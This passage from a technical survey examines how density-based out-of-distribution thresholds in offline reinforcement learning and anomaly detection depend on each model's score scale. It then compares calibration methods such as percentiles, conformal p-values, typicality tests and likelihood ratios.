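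| Comparison | Difference | Can a new τ repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| One diffusion model with two kinds of dequantisation noise | About 298 nats on average | Probably, if individual images shift by similar amounts |
| VAE, Glow and PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 | Same order of averages, very different gaps | Partly; penalties need rescaling |
| VAE and Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST | Constant images move from below clothing to above it, on average | Almost certainly not |
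| Diffusion models of pixels and of features | SVHN moves from above CIFAR-10 to below it | No |
| Different density estimators on the same features | AUROC from about 0.6 to above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 | No |

The evidence that models rank inputs differently is stronger than the evidence that their scores differ only by an offset. If two models have different AUROCs on the same inputs, they must order at least one pair of ID and OOD inputs differently. Averages are weaker evidence of a ranking change, because a non-linear stretch of the scale can swap two averages without changing the order of any inputs. Such a stretch is unlikely to explain the results for constant images, where the gaps are so large. Two models' averages can also differ by the same amount on every dataset while the difference varies from image to image, and two models with equal AUROCs can make mistakes on different inputs.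 Establishing that a difference is only an offset therefore requires plotting one model's scores against the other's for each input.

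## How systems with one density model set their threshold

Most control systems that use a density threshold have only one density model. Their designers pick the model first, then adjust a threshold or a penalty until the system performs well. Some designers set the threshold at a statistic of the training scores, such as a percentile, which changes with the model's scale, while others choose a fixed number. Even when the threshold changes with the scale, another setting, usually the penalty weight, often depends on the scale too.

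### A constraint on future density

A step can look familiar and still lead somewhere with no familiar way out. To prevent this, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, constrain the lowest density that the agent will meet later, not just the current one. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a stable point. For a state s and an action a, the score is

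G(s, a) = min over later actions of [ max over time steps of −log p(state, action) ]

This is the worst NLL on the best route open to the agent. If G(s, a) is at most −τ, some sequence of later actions keeps the log-density at or above τ indefinitely. An algorithm can find G by starting from the NLL and repeatedly applying

new G(s, a) = max( −log p(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) )

where s′ is the next state. The guarantee holds for a correct G in a system without randomness.

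An agent that plans ahead with an ordinary density threshold can still end up where there is little data. Kang and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves along a line and earns reward for moving right. The data nearly run out after H steps to the right, while on the left they end at a place where the agent can safely stay. A planner that checks the density of its next H steps goes right, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the density, and enters the low-density region just after its plan ends. A planner constrained by G goes left instead.

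Kang and colleagues fitted normalising flows to recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient receiving insulin. They compared G with a plain density threshold and with the disagreement among five models of the dynamics. Disagreement is a variance in the units of the state, so it can't be compared with a threshold in nats. They therefore expressed every threshold as a percentile, the share of the training data whose value under the constraint function falls below that threshold.

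With the threshold at the 0th percentile, the hopper fell over. At the 50th it hopped to its goal, and at the 100th it stood still. Low thresholds led to low reward and many failures because the planner exploited errors in the learned dynamics, while high thresholds led to few failures but also little reward. The G constraint performed best on all three tasks when each method used its own best threshold. Finding those thresholds required running the policy in the simulator, which isn't possible when an agent must learn entirely from recorded data.

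The percentile rule makes G unusually robust to a change of scale. An increasing function doesn't change which value is the minimum or maximum, so two density models that rank all inputs identically also give the same ranking by G, and the same decisions when the threshold is set at the same percentile.

With discounting, a change of units can change which step determines the result. Kang and colleagues multiplied the value of the next step by 0.9 for the insulin task, but used no discount for the other two tasks. Suppose a run has two steps, with NLLs of 5 and 5.2. The discounted rule takes the larger of 5 and 4.68, so the first step determines the result. If a change of units lowers both NLLs by 10, the rule takes the larger of −5 and −4.32, so the second step determines it.

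The formal guarantee for an imperfect density model also depends on absolute values, because it weakens by at least the largest error in the model's log-density. An estimator that lacks its normalising constant could therefore make the right decisions at a given percentile and still have a useless guarantee about the true density.

### A penalty for weaning patients off a heart pump

CORMPO, whose first author also led the walker comparison, applies a density penalty to a medical decision. Doctors use a small pump to support patients whose hearts can't supply enough blood, and lower the pump level in steps as the patients recover. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses records from 379 patients to learn when to lower it. Each state contains six readings of 12 measurements over an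 hour, and the action is one of eight pump levels. Because an unproven policy (a rule for choosing actions) can't be tried on patients, the paper evaluates its policy in a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts how a patient will respond.

A kernel density estimator scores each state and action together, and the reward becomes

penalised reward = reward − λ · (τ − log p(s, a))

This penalty has no upper or lower limit, unlike the one with the hyperbolic tangent. It adds reward when an input's log-likelihood is above τ and subtracts more the further the log-likelihood falls below τ. Adding a constant to every log-likelihood has no effect if τ shifts by the same amount, but a change in their spread still changes the reward. With λ = 0.005, the value for the patient data, each nat changes the reward by 0.005. The part of the reward that measures the patient's condition runs from −2 to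 2, so a spread of a few nats has little effect on the total reward. If a linear VAE had the 187-nat standard deviation from the earlier worked example, a difference of one standard deviation would change the reward by about 0.94.

Tumay and colleagues set τ as a percentile of the log-densities. On synthetic data, they chose the 20th percentile because it minimised the variance of the scores on the ID side. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, cutting off more of the lower tail always reduces this variance, so the criterion alone would select the highest percentile in the search. For the patient data, they chose the 35th percentile because the training and validation data differed. About a third of the data used to set this threshold therefore falls on the OOD side. That would be far too strict for an alarm, but it can work here because the penalty is so small.

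They tuned the weight λ by trial in the digital twin. It was 0.005 for the patient data and for clean synthetic data, but 16 times higher, at 0.08, for a noisy version of the synthetic data. The density model was of the same kind, although they also changed other parts of the reward. In their theory, λ also depends on the density model, because it is proportional to how quickly errors in the dynamics grow with each nat below τ.

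In an additional experiment, Tumay and colleagues replaced the kernel density estimator with RealNVP. The table compares both versions with other policies on the patient data. Its last column measures abrupt changes in pump level, for which lower is better:

| Policy | Patient-condition reward | Abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded decisions | 0.557 | 1.79 |
| Best competing method | 0.530 | 0.599 |
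| Same training algorithm without the density penalty or added clinical rewards | 0.420 | 0.459 |
| CORMPO, kernel density estimator | 0.687 | 0.018 |
| CORMPO, RealNVP | 0.516 | 0.258 |

CORMPO loses its lead over the best competing method when it uses RealNVP. Tumay and colleagues conclude that calibrating the method to different density estimators needs more work. They don't report τ or λ for the RealNVP version, so the drop could come from a badly scaled penalty, a worse ranking or both. The drop is also not much larger than the variation between training runs, whose standard deviations are 0.106 for the kernel version and 0.126 for RealNVP. The absolute scores should also be interpreted with caution, because the digital twin used to evaluate the policies also guided the choice of λ.

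### From a VAE bound to a flow

SPOT (2022) and its successor CPED score only how likely an action is in a given state under the recorded behaviour. SPOT estimates this likelihood with a VAE's lower bound. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that VAEs estimate such densities poorly when the data contain several distinct behaviours. CPED instead uses a normalising flow, trained partly by maximum likelihood and partly as a GAN, against a second network that tries to tell the flow's samples from real data.

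CPED treats an action as safe if its NLL is below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues found quantiles hard to choose in high dimensions, so they use the mean NLL of the current training batch instead. This threshold moves with any shift in the model's offset, even while the flow is still learning. It is also strict, since for the 23-dimensional standard Gaussian, a threshold at the mean would flag about 46% of ID inputs as OOD. CPED can tolerate this because it uses the threshold to penalize the policy rather than to ban actions outright.

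The weight of that penalty doesn't adjust to the scale automatically. Zhang and colleagues start with a strong penalty and weaken it after 200,000 to 300,000 training steps. This schedule clearly beat a constant weight on most simulated-robot tasks. They also tried a changing weight in SPOT on three randomly chosen tasks, where it performed about as well as SPOT's own constant weight or worse. Changing the weight therefore helped with the flow but not with SPOT's VAE bound, though the two systems differ in other ways.

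CPED's better density model brought at most a modest gain over SPOT. Over nine robot tasks, CPED's normalised scores totalled 791.7, against 773.0 for SPOT. Over six maze tasks, the totals were 376.8 and 359.6. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations reported for CPED's totals.

### Scoring whole transitions and predicted states

MOOD-CRL has the threshold most sensitive to a change of model. *Out of Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL via Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes how it fits a flow whose connections follow a given graph of physical causes, such as velocity affecting position. The flow is both the simulator and the density model, and it scores the state, action, next state and reward together. MOOD-CRL ends a simulated episode when the log-density falls below ε, a negative number that the user chooses, rather than applying a density penalty to the reward.

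Even for a single kind of flow, ε has to suit the task. A complete transition has 10 numbers for the paper's inverted pendulum and 41 for its two-legged "cheetah". If these were independent standard Gaussian variables, the log-density would average about −14 for the pendulum and −58 for the cheetah. A threshold of −30 would then almost never stop a pendulum simulation but almost always stop a cheetah simulation. Requiring ε to be negative is also arbitrary, since log-densities can be positive. The paper's ablations vary the prediction model, the learning algorithm and the quality of the data, but not ε.

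*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2025) presents DASP, which scores the state that an action is likely to produce. During training, DASP adds noise to recorded states and rewards the policy for actions that lead back to dense regions. The score comes from a VAE-style loss that combines a squared reconstruction error with KL divergences between distributions of codes. DASP clips this loss at a threshold τ because the aim is sufficient density, not maximum density. A weight α balances the result against the expected future reward.

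The squared error equals the NLL of a Gaussian decoder with variance 1/2, minus a constant of (d/2) ln π, which is 6.3 nats for the hopper's 11-dimensional state. A fixed τ tuned on this loss would therefore be wrong for a VAE that reports the complete bound. Changing the units of the state also doesn't shift the loss by a constant, as it would a true log-density. If every coordinate becomes ten times larger, the squared errors grow a hundredfold while the KL terms need not change.

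With its own settings, DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 robot tasks, compared with 86.2 for the next best method and 78.8 for SPOT. It also recovered well from disturbances, though not always best. Under the largest disturbances, its score fell by 20.5% on the cheetah robot and 15.8% on the hopper, where the strongest competitor's fell by only 10.2%. These results support the method as a whole, including its training on noisy states, but don't isolate the effect of the density score it uses.

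### Replacing likelihood with denoising error

DOSER uses reconstruction error instead of log-likelihood. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that VAEs tend to average distinct behaviours. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive straight into it. DOSER instead trains one diffusion model on actions and another on states. It adds noise to an input, uses the network to remove the noise in a single step, and measures the distance between the original and the result. A large distance means that the input is probably OOD.

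This distance has the units of the action or state, so a threshold in nats would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues set each threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. An action whose error exceeds its threshold still earns the agent a bonus if the predicted next state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one reached by the best familiar action. Otherwise, training pushes the action's estimated value towards the lowest possible value.

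DOSER uses the error only for yes-or-no decisions, so the size of the error doesn't affect any penalty weight. Another detector that ranked inputs identically would make the same decisions at the same percentile. A percentile of training errors can still be unreliable as a threshold if the model has overfitted, as in the earlier CIFAR-100 example.

The error also depends on the noise level. Suppose the data follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and the network denoises as well as possible. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an extreme input at 4 has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.11. With a noise standard deviation of 2, an ordinary input at 0 has a typical error of 0.4. One threshold for both levels could therefore flag the ordinary input and pass the extreme one. If both inputs are tested at the higher noise level, the extreme input's error is about 3.2, so the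 two are easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating several random noise levels, which reduces this problem.

### What a replacement would leave intact

The systems differ in which settings would follow a new model's scale:

| System | What it scores | Threshold | Setting that may need retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov density model | State and action, now and later | Percentile of training values | Discount, if below 1 |
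| CORMPO | State and action | 20th or 35th percentile | λ |
| CPED | Action in a given state | Mean of the training batch | Penalty weight |
| MOOD-CRL | Whole transition | Fixed negative number | ε |
| DASP | Predicted next state | Clipping point τ | τ and α |
| DOSER | Action and next state, separately | Percentile of training errors | Percentile, if the ranking changes |

The good results in these papers show that a density threshold can work after tuning, but they give little evidence about whether the tuned values would suit another model. That question can't be answered by comparing SPOT with CPED, or VAE detectors with DOSER, because each pair also differs in its threshold rule or learning algorithm. The newer methods were also designed to fix poor density estimates, not mismatched scales.

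A direct test would replace only the density model and measure the reward twice, first with the old τ and λ and then after retuning both. The difference would show how much reward is lost by keeping the old settings. If the reward after retuning were still lower than with the original model, the likely cause would be the new model's ranking or the shape of its scores. Among the systems in the table, CORMPO comes closest to this test with its RealNVP experiment, but the paper reports only one of the two results.

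## Methods for putting scores on a common scale

An engineer who replaces a density model can score a sample of in-distribution data with the new model and express every later score relative to that sample's scores. Different ways of doing this remove different parts of the mismatch between the two models.

### Percentiles of held-out scores

The simplest method sets τ at a percentile of the new model's scores on ID data held out from training. If τ is the 1st percentile, the rule rejects about 1% of ID inputs under any model. If a model leaves a constant out of its scores, τ shifts by the same amount as the scores, so the rule still rejects the same inputs. The user still has to choose the percentile, and a bad choice can make a detector perform badly even if it ranks inputs well.

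Using training data instead can set the threshold far too high. In the 23-dimensional Gaussian example, suppose the kernel density estimator has a bandwidth of 1 and 10,000 training examples. Every training example sits at the centre of its own kernel, so its log-density is at least −21.14 − ln 10,000, or −30.35. New ID inputs average about −34.9. A threshold at any percentile of the training scores would therefore reject almost every new ID input.

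Setting thresholds at a held-out percentile puts yes-or-no decisions on a common scale, but not the size of a graded penalty. The exact flow and the kernel density estimator both reject inputs whose squared length S is above 41.6. An input with S = 45.6 scores 2 nats below the flow's τ but only 1 nat below the estimator's, because the estimator's scores have half the spread. The tanh penalty is therefore 0.96 of its maximum under the flow and 0.76 under the estimator.

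Differences in ranking also remain. If all 23 features of this input are equally large, the linear VAE with a decoder variance of 0.1 scores it about 15 nats above the model's τ, so the input receives no penalty.

### Mean and standard deviation

Standardising subtracts the model's average ID score and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (log p(x) − average) / standard deviation

Standardizing each model's scores removes the differences in both offset and spread. The standardized score z is (23 − S)/6.78 for both the exact flow and the kernel density estimator, because both scores decrease linearly with S. The input with S = 45.6 is 0.59 standard deviations beyond the threshold under either model. If the shortfall is measured in standard deviations, the tanh penalty is 0.53 of its maximum for both.

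Scores from other models can have a different shape, and then the same z does not mean the same thing. The flow's 1st percentile is at z = −2.75. Applying that cut-off elsewhere gives:

| Scores | ID inputs rejected at z = −2.75 |
|---|---|
| Bell-shaped scores | 0.3% |
| Exact flow or kernel density estimator, 23 features | 1.0% |
| Linear VAE, decoder variance 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Exact model of a single Gaussian feature | 2.7% |

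A safer approach combines the two methods by taking τ from a percentile and using the standard deviation only to scale the shortfall below τ.

Researchers who study outlier detection often lack a clean ID sample, because they look for outliers in the same unlabelled data that they use to set the scale. Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores*, examine a common conversion for this setting. It turns an outlier score s, such as the NLL, into a number between 0 and 1:

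outlier probability = max(0, erf((s − μ) / (σ√2)))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve closely related to the Gaussian distribution. Outliers are a problem because they raise both μ and σ. Suppose 95% of the scores follow a standard Gaussian and the other 5% are all at 10. A score of 3 would be scaled to 0.997 without the outliers, but only to about 0.7 with them.

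Röchner and colleagues replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a multiple of the median distance from the median. A few extreme values barely change either of these, and the probability for the score of 3 rises to 0.994. They compared such variants on 231 combinations of dataset and detector and found that the variants can improve the probabilities given to outliers. On their example dataset, the probabilities for normal inputs became slightly worse.

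*A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng, 2023) describes the same problem for detectors that measure the distance to nearby examples. The scores differ in scale, range and meaning, and the same score from one detector can indicate different degrees of abnormality on different datasets. The paper's conversion uses distances that these detectors already compute and usually discard. It estimates how distances are distributed in the data and gives the position of an input's score in that distribution. The conversion preserves the ranking, so it did not affect detection performance in the paper's experiments.

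### Density p-values

Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, monitored a computer network with about 2,500 density models, two for each internal address. The models all changed as new traffic arrived, and together they produced about two million scores in five hours. Nobody could tune 2,500 thresholds by hand, and a fixed threshold on the log-density would have meant something different for each model and each hour.

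Their solution gives each input a density p-value, the probability that a random draw from the model has a density no higher than the input's:

p-value of x = P( f(T) ≤ f(x) ), where T is a random draw from the density f

The result is always between 0 and 1. It depends only on the order of the densities, so differences in offset, spread and shape disappear.

If the data follow f, the chance of a p-value at or below β is at most β. The expected number of alerts among N inputs is then at most βN, whichever models produced the scores. A team that receives 400,000 scores an hour and can investigate 40 alerts in that time would set β to 0.0001 for every detector. The bound applies to the long-run average, so a burst of strange traffic still produces many alerts at once.

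The number of alerts can fall well below the bound if many inputs share exactly the same density. Bridges and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes in which the operator can flag either nothing or one sixth of all events. With a uniform distribution, the operator can flag either all events or none.

A more serious limitation is that this p-value refers to draws from the model, which need not resemble the real data. For the 23-dimensional example, the share of ID inputs with a p-value of at most 0.01 is:

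| Model | ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Exact flow | 1% |
| Kernel density estimator, bandwidth 1 | about 1 in 100 million |
| Linear VAE, decoder variance 0.1 | about 92% |

The kernel density estimator's distribution is wider than the data, so nearly every real input appears ordinary under it, while the VAE's distribution is too narrow, so nearly every real input appears extreme.

Bridges and colleagues use this weakness to check whether a model fits. If a detector raises clearly more alerts than βN, its model does not fit the data and needs retraining. They demonstrate this on a second system, whose alert rate they could not regulate. That system fitted a Gaussian to a summary of real network traffic every 30 seconds. Too few alerts can also indicate a poor fit when the density has no ties, as with the kernel density estimator above.

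If a model fits imperfectly, the engineer can set the threshold with held-out ID data instead of draws from the model. The p-value is then the share of ID data whose density is no higher than the input's. Under this definition, the flow and the kernel density estimator agree again, and both give the input with S = 45.6 a p-value of about 0.003.

### Conformal p-values

With a finite sample, simply counting held-out scores can give a p-value of exactly zero, which overstates the evidence. The conformal p-value adds the new input to the count. For n held-out calibration inputs, it is

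p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

If the new input is ID, the probability that p is at most α is at most α. To prove this, suppose there are no ties and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. The new score's rank, counted from the lowest, is then equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. This rank is the numerator of p, so p ≤ α when the rank is at most α(n + 1). At most a fraction α of the possible ranks satisfy this. Ties can only make p larger.

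The proof does not depend on the density model, so a flow, a loose diffusion bound and an estimator without its constant all get the same guarantee, provided that each has its own calibration scores. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) also state in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that, without ties, the false-alarm rate is at least α − 1/(n + 1). A large calibration set therefore brings the rate close to α.

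The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.01, the rate for one particular set has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around 1%. With 99 inputs, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point.

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches all 100, it will also flag about 1,000 ID inputs, so roughly 91% of its alarms will be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs at or below α.

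That promise holds only if α is fixed in advance. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, point out that people often raise α after seeing the results because it flagged too few inputs. They compute an upper bound on the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms, which holds for every cut-off at once with, say, 90% probability. The joint distribution of the ranks of ID inputs is the same for every dataset and density model, so they can simulate it with random numbers. They use the simulations to build a curve that the number of low p-values among ID inputs rarely exceeds.

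The conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs. To flag 100 inputs out of 100,000 with α = 0.1, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs p-values of 0.0001 or less, and so at least 9,999 calibration inputs. This limit also makes a graded penalty based on the p-value flat far from the data. With 999 calibration inputs, every input with S above roughly 50 gets a p-value of 0.001, so an agent in that region would receive no extra reward for moving part of the way back. CORMPO's unlimited penalty would lose all its slope there, where the tanh penalty is already nearly flat.

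Above the floor, a penalty based on the p-value transfers between models that rank inputs identically. If the shortfall is ln(α/p) with α = 0.01, the input with S = 45.6 gets about 80% of the maximum tanh penalty under both the flow and the kernel density estimator.

### Calibration data that don't match

Exchangeability is a strong assumption in control tasks. A new policy visits situations in different proportions from the recorded data, even if each situation is familiar. Consecutive steps of a run also resemble each other, so a thousand steps from one run carry much less information than a thousand from separate runs.

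If the change in proportions is known, weights can correct for it. *ConfHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) does this in drug design, to certify that a batch of computer-generated molecules contains at least one with a desired property. The generated molecules follow a different distribution from the laboratory-tested ones used for calibration, so the p-value weights molecules by the ratio of the new density to the old. In the simplest version, a calibration example that is three times as common in the new data as in the old counts three times. The guarantee is exact when the ratio is known. In practice someone usually has to estimate how the two densities compare at each point, which is close to the original problem.

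Unnoticed outliers in the calibration set are another common fault. They usually make the detector too cautious about raising alarms. Most of them have low scores, so they fill the bottom of the calibration ranking, and a new OOD input no longer looks unusual beside them. With n₀ ID inputs and n₁ outliers in the calibration set, Bashari and colleagues prove that

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F)

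where F is the expected share of the outliers that score above the detector's cut-off. The rate stays below α as long as F is less than 1 − α. It can exceed α if the model gives outliers high scores, as Glow does for house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. But F can't be more than 1, so the damage is small. With 950 ID inputs and 50 outliers, a target of 1% becomes 1.05% at worst.

The loss of detections is much larger. Bashari and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data, six other image sets as sources of outliers, and a detector that works on features from an image classifier. With 5% contamination and a target of 1%, the averages were:

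| Treatment of the calibration set | False-alarm rate | OOD detections, relative to no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove the most suspicious 5% without checking | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label the 50 most suspicious inputs and remove the true outliers | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Label 50 random inputs and keep only the ID ones | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every outlier, which requires labelling everything | 0.9% | 1.96 |

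Removing suspicious inputs without checking them also deletes unusual in-distribution inputs, and the false-alarm rate more than triples. The small clean set fails because, with at most 50 calibration inputs, no p-value can be lower than about 0.02, so the detector never raises an alarm at the 1% level. Labelling 50 well-chosen inputs recovers most of the lost detections.

### Two-sided and combined tests

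The methods above all keep the model's ranking of inputs, so none can correct a model that assigns higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs than to in-distribution ones. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues changes the ranking because it flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. It computes the average NLL of a batch of M inputs and measures its distance from the average NLL of the training data. The limit on that distance is the 99th percentile of the distances for many random batches of the same size drawn from held-out data. Subtracting the model's own training average removes the offset between models' scores, and the percentile accounts for differences in their spread.

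Nalisnick and colleagues applied the same procedure to three models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the set of clothing pictures. With batches of 10 images, the share of batches that each one flagged was:

| Model | Clothing (false alarms) | MNIST digits | NotMNIST letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| PixelCNN | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Calibration made the false-alarm rates similar, but the models still gave very different results on letters. PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters and clothing overlap almost perfectly, so it flagged only 1% of the letter batches even with 25 images per batch. Relying on batches is also a problem when images must be judged one at a time. With two images per batch, Glow flagged only 14% of the digit batches.

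Glow had a similar problem after training on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new portraits, so no limit on this distance could flag the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging new portraits. Morningstar and colleagues found that this happened because the log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, the volume correction and the log-density in the flow's latent space, where the data become simple noise. The CIFAR-10 images had an unusual combination of the two terms, but the differences cancelled in the sum.

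Their method, density of states estimation (DoSE), therefore keeps the terms apart. For Glow it computes the log-likelihood and each of its two terms for all training images, then fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimator to each of the three statistics. A new image's score is the sum of the three log-densities. The engineer sets the threshold by deciding how many validation images to discard. On single images, the AUROCs were:

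| Glow trained on | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 |

Fitting a density to each statistic accounts for its offset and spread. But a non-linear change to a statistic, such as taking its logarithm, also changes the density, and so can change which inputs look rare. The statistics also depend on the type of model. Morningstar and colleagues used a different set of five for VAEs.

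Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, looked for statistics that work for any model with a differentiable likelihood. They combine typicality with Rao's score test, a classical test based on the gradient g of an input's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. The statistic is

gᵀ I⁻¹ g

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much these gradients normally vary. A large value means that fitting this input would pull the parameters far from their trained values. The full matrix is too large for a neural network, so the researchers keep only an approximation of its diagonal, or replace it with the identity.

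A simple case shows why the two tests complement each other. If the data follow a D-dimensional standard Gaussian and the model's only parameter is its mean, the score statistic for a batch is the squared length of the sum of its inputs. An input at the centre gives zero and passes, though the typicality test rejects it when D is large. Two OOD inputs drawn from the same Gaussian, but restricted to positive coordinates, have typical individual lengths. Their sum, however, has an average squared length of about 3.3D, compared with 2D for in-distribution pairs, because positive coordinates don't cancel, so the score test rejects them.

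The two statistics have unrelated scales, so Bergamin and colleagues convert each into a p-value on held-out data and combine the two with Fisher's method:

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

For independent tests of an ID input, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Two p-values of 0.04, neither of them remarkable, combine to about 0.012. The single-image AUROCs include:

| ID and OOD data | Model | Likelihood | Typicality | Score test | Combined |
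|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++ with dropout | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Glow, RMSProp optimiser | 0.197 | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Glow, Adam optimiser | 0.122 | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Hierarchical VAE | 0.262 | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++, first version | 0.155 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
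| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Glow, RMSProp optimiser | 0.063 | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Hierarchical VAE | 0.064 | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 |

Combining the two tests doesn't always beat the better one, but it avoids the worst results of either. Replacing a model can change how well a test works, even when log-likelihoods stay similar. The two Glow models on clothing had similar log-likelihoods and differed only in their optimiser, yet typicality did no better than chance on one and clearly better than chance on the other. When Bergamin and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the combined p-values, it controlled false alarms well on clothing, but for CIFAR-10 models only at the less strict settings.

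### Testing the noise that a flow produces

A flow can also support a test that ignores likelihood. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, run a continuous-time flow backwards, from an image to the latent space. A perfect flow turns an ID image of 3,072 values into 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian. That is a large enough sample to test from a single image. Their method measures two things:

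- The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the values and compares their distribution with the Gaussian curve.
- A second statistic divides the standard deviation of the values' power spectrum by its mean. The result is about 1 for pure noise and higher if neighbouring values are related.

It converts each statistic to its percentile among held-out ID images and keeps the higher of the two. No trace integral is involved, so the random trace errors of continuous-time flows play no part. All the methods in this table used the same trained flows:

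| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DoSE scores 0.973 with Glow but 0.802 with this flow, so a correction that works well on one density model can lose much of its advantage on another. The noise test also had the highest average score across 19 kinds of image corruption, at 0.85 compared with 0.78 for DoSE, but it scored only 0.60 on reduced contrast.

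The higher of two percentiles is not itself a percentile, because it gives an input two chances to look extreme. Bomatter and colleagues correct for this by splitting the held-out data, using one half to compute percentiles for the two statistics and the other half to estimate the distribution of the higher percentile. Measured false-alarm rates then matched the targets closely. However, with 5,000 held-out images and a target of 1%, the accompanying theorem guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below about 16%, with 95% probability. Applying the conformal formula to the second half would limit the average false-alarm rate to 1%.

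The test has weaknesses that the AUROCs don't show. Eighteen images tied at the maximum score of 1, the same kind of ceiling that conformal p-values have. Some ID images with large plain backgrounds also scored as highly abnormal, because the flow fails to turn such areas into noise. With 23 features instead of 3,072, both statistics would be computed from little data, and a power spectrum means little when the features are table columns in an arbitrary order. The result also depends on which latent space training happened to produce. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so two flows can define the same density and still turn the same input into different noise, which can change the test result.

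### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the ID model p with a second density model b, called the background model, and treats a low value of log p(x) − log b(x) as a sign of OOD data. Its great attraction is that it does not depend on coordinates. If y = f(x) is any invertible change of coordinates, both log-densities lose the same term:

[log p(x) − ln |det J(x)|] − [log b(x) − ln |det J(x)|] = log p(x) − log b(x)

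The cancellation happens separately at every point, so it also works for non-linear changes of coordinates. In the particle-physics example, taking the logarithm of both masses multiplies both models' densities by m₁ × m₂ and leaves their ratio unchanged. Both models must score the same inputs in the same coordinates, with the same dequantisation. Errors cancel only if the two models share them, so a missing constant or a loose bound in only one model distorts the ratio.

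The ranking of inputs by a likelihood ratio depends on the background model, much as their ranking by density depends on the coordinates. A density threshold is a ratio test with a uniform background, and changing the background can reverse the ranking. In the 23-dimensional example, a Gaussian background with twice the standard deviation gives a log-ratio of 15.9 − 0.375S, so inputs far from the centre are classed as OOD. A background with half the standard deviation gives −15.9 + 1.5S, so inputs near the centre are classed as OOD. Each test is the best possible if its background correctly describes the OOD inputs.

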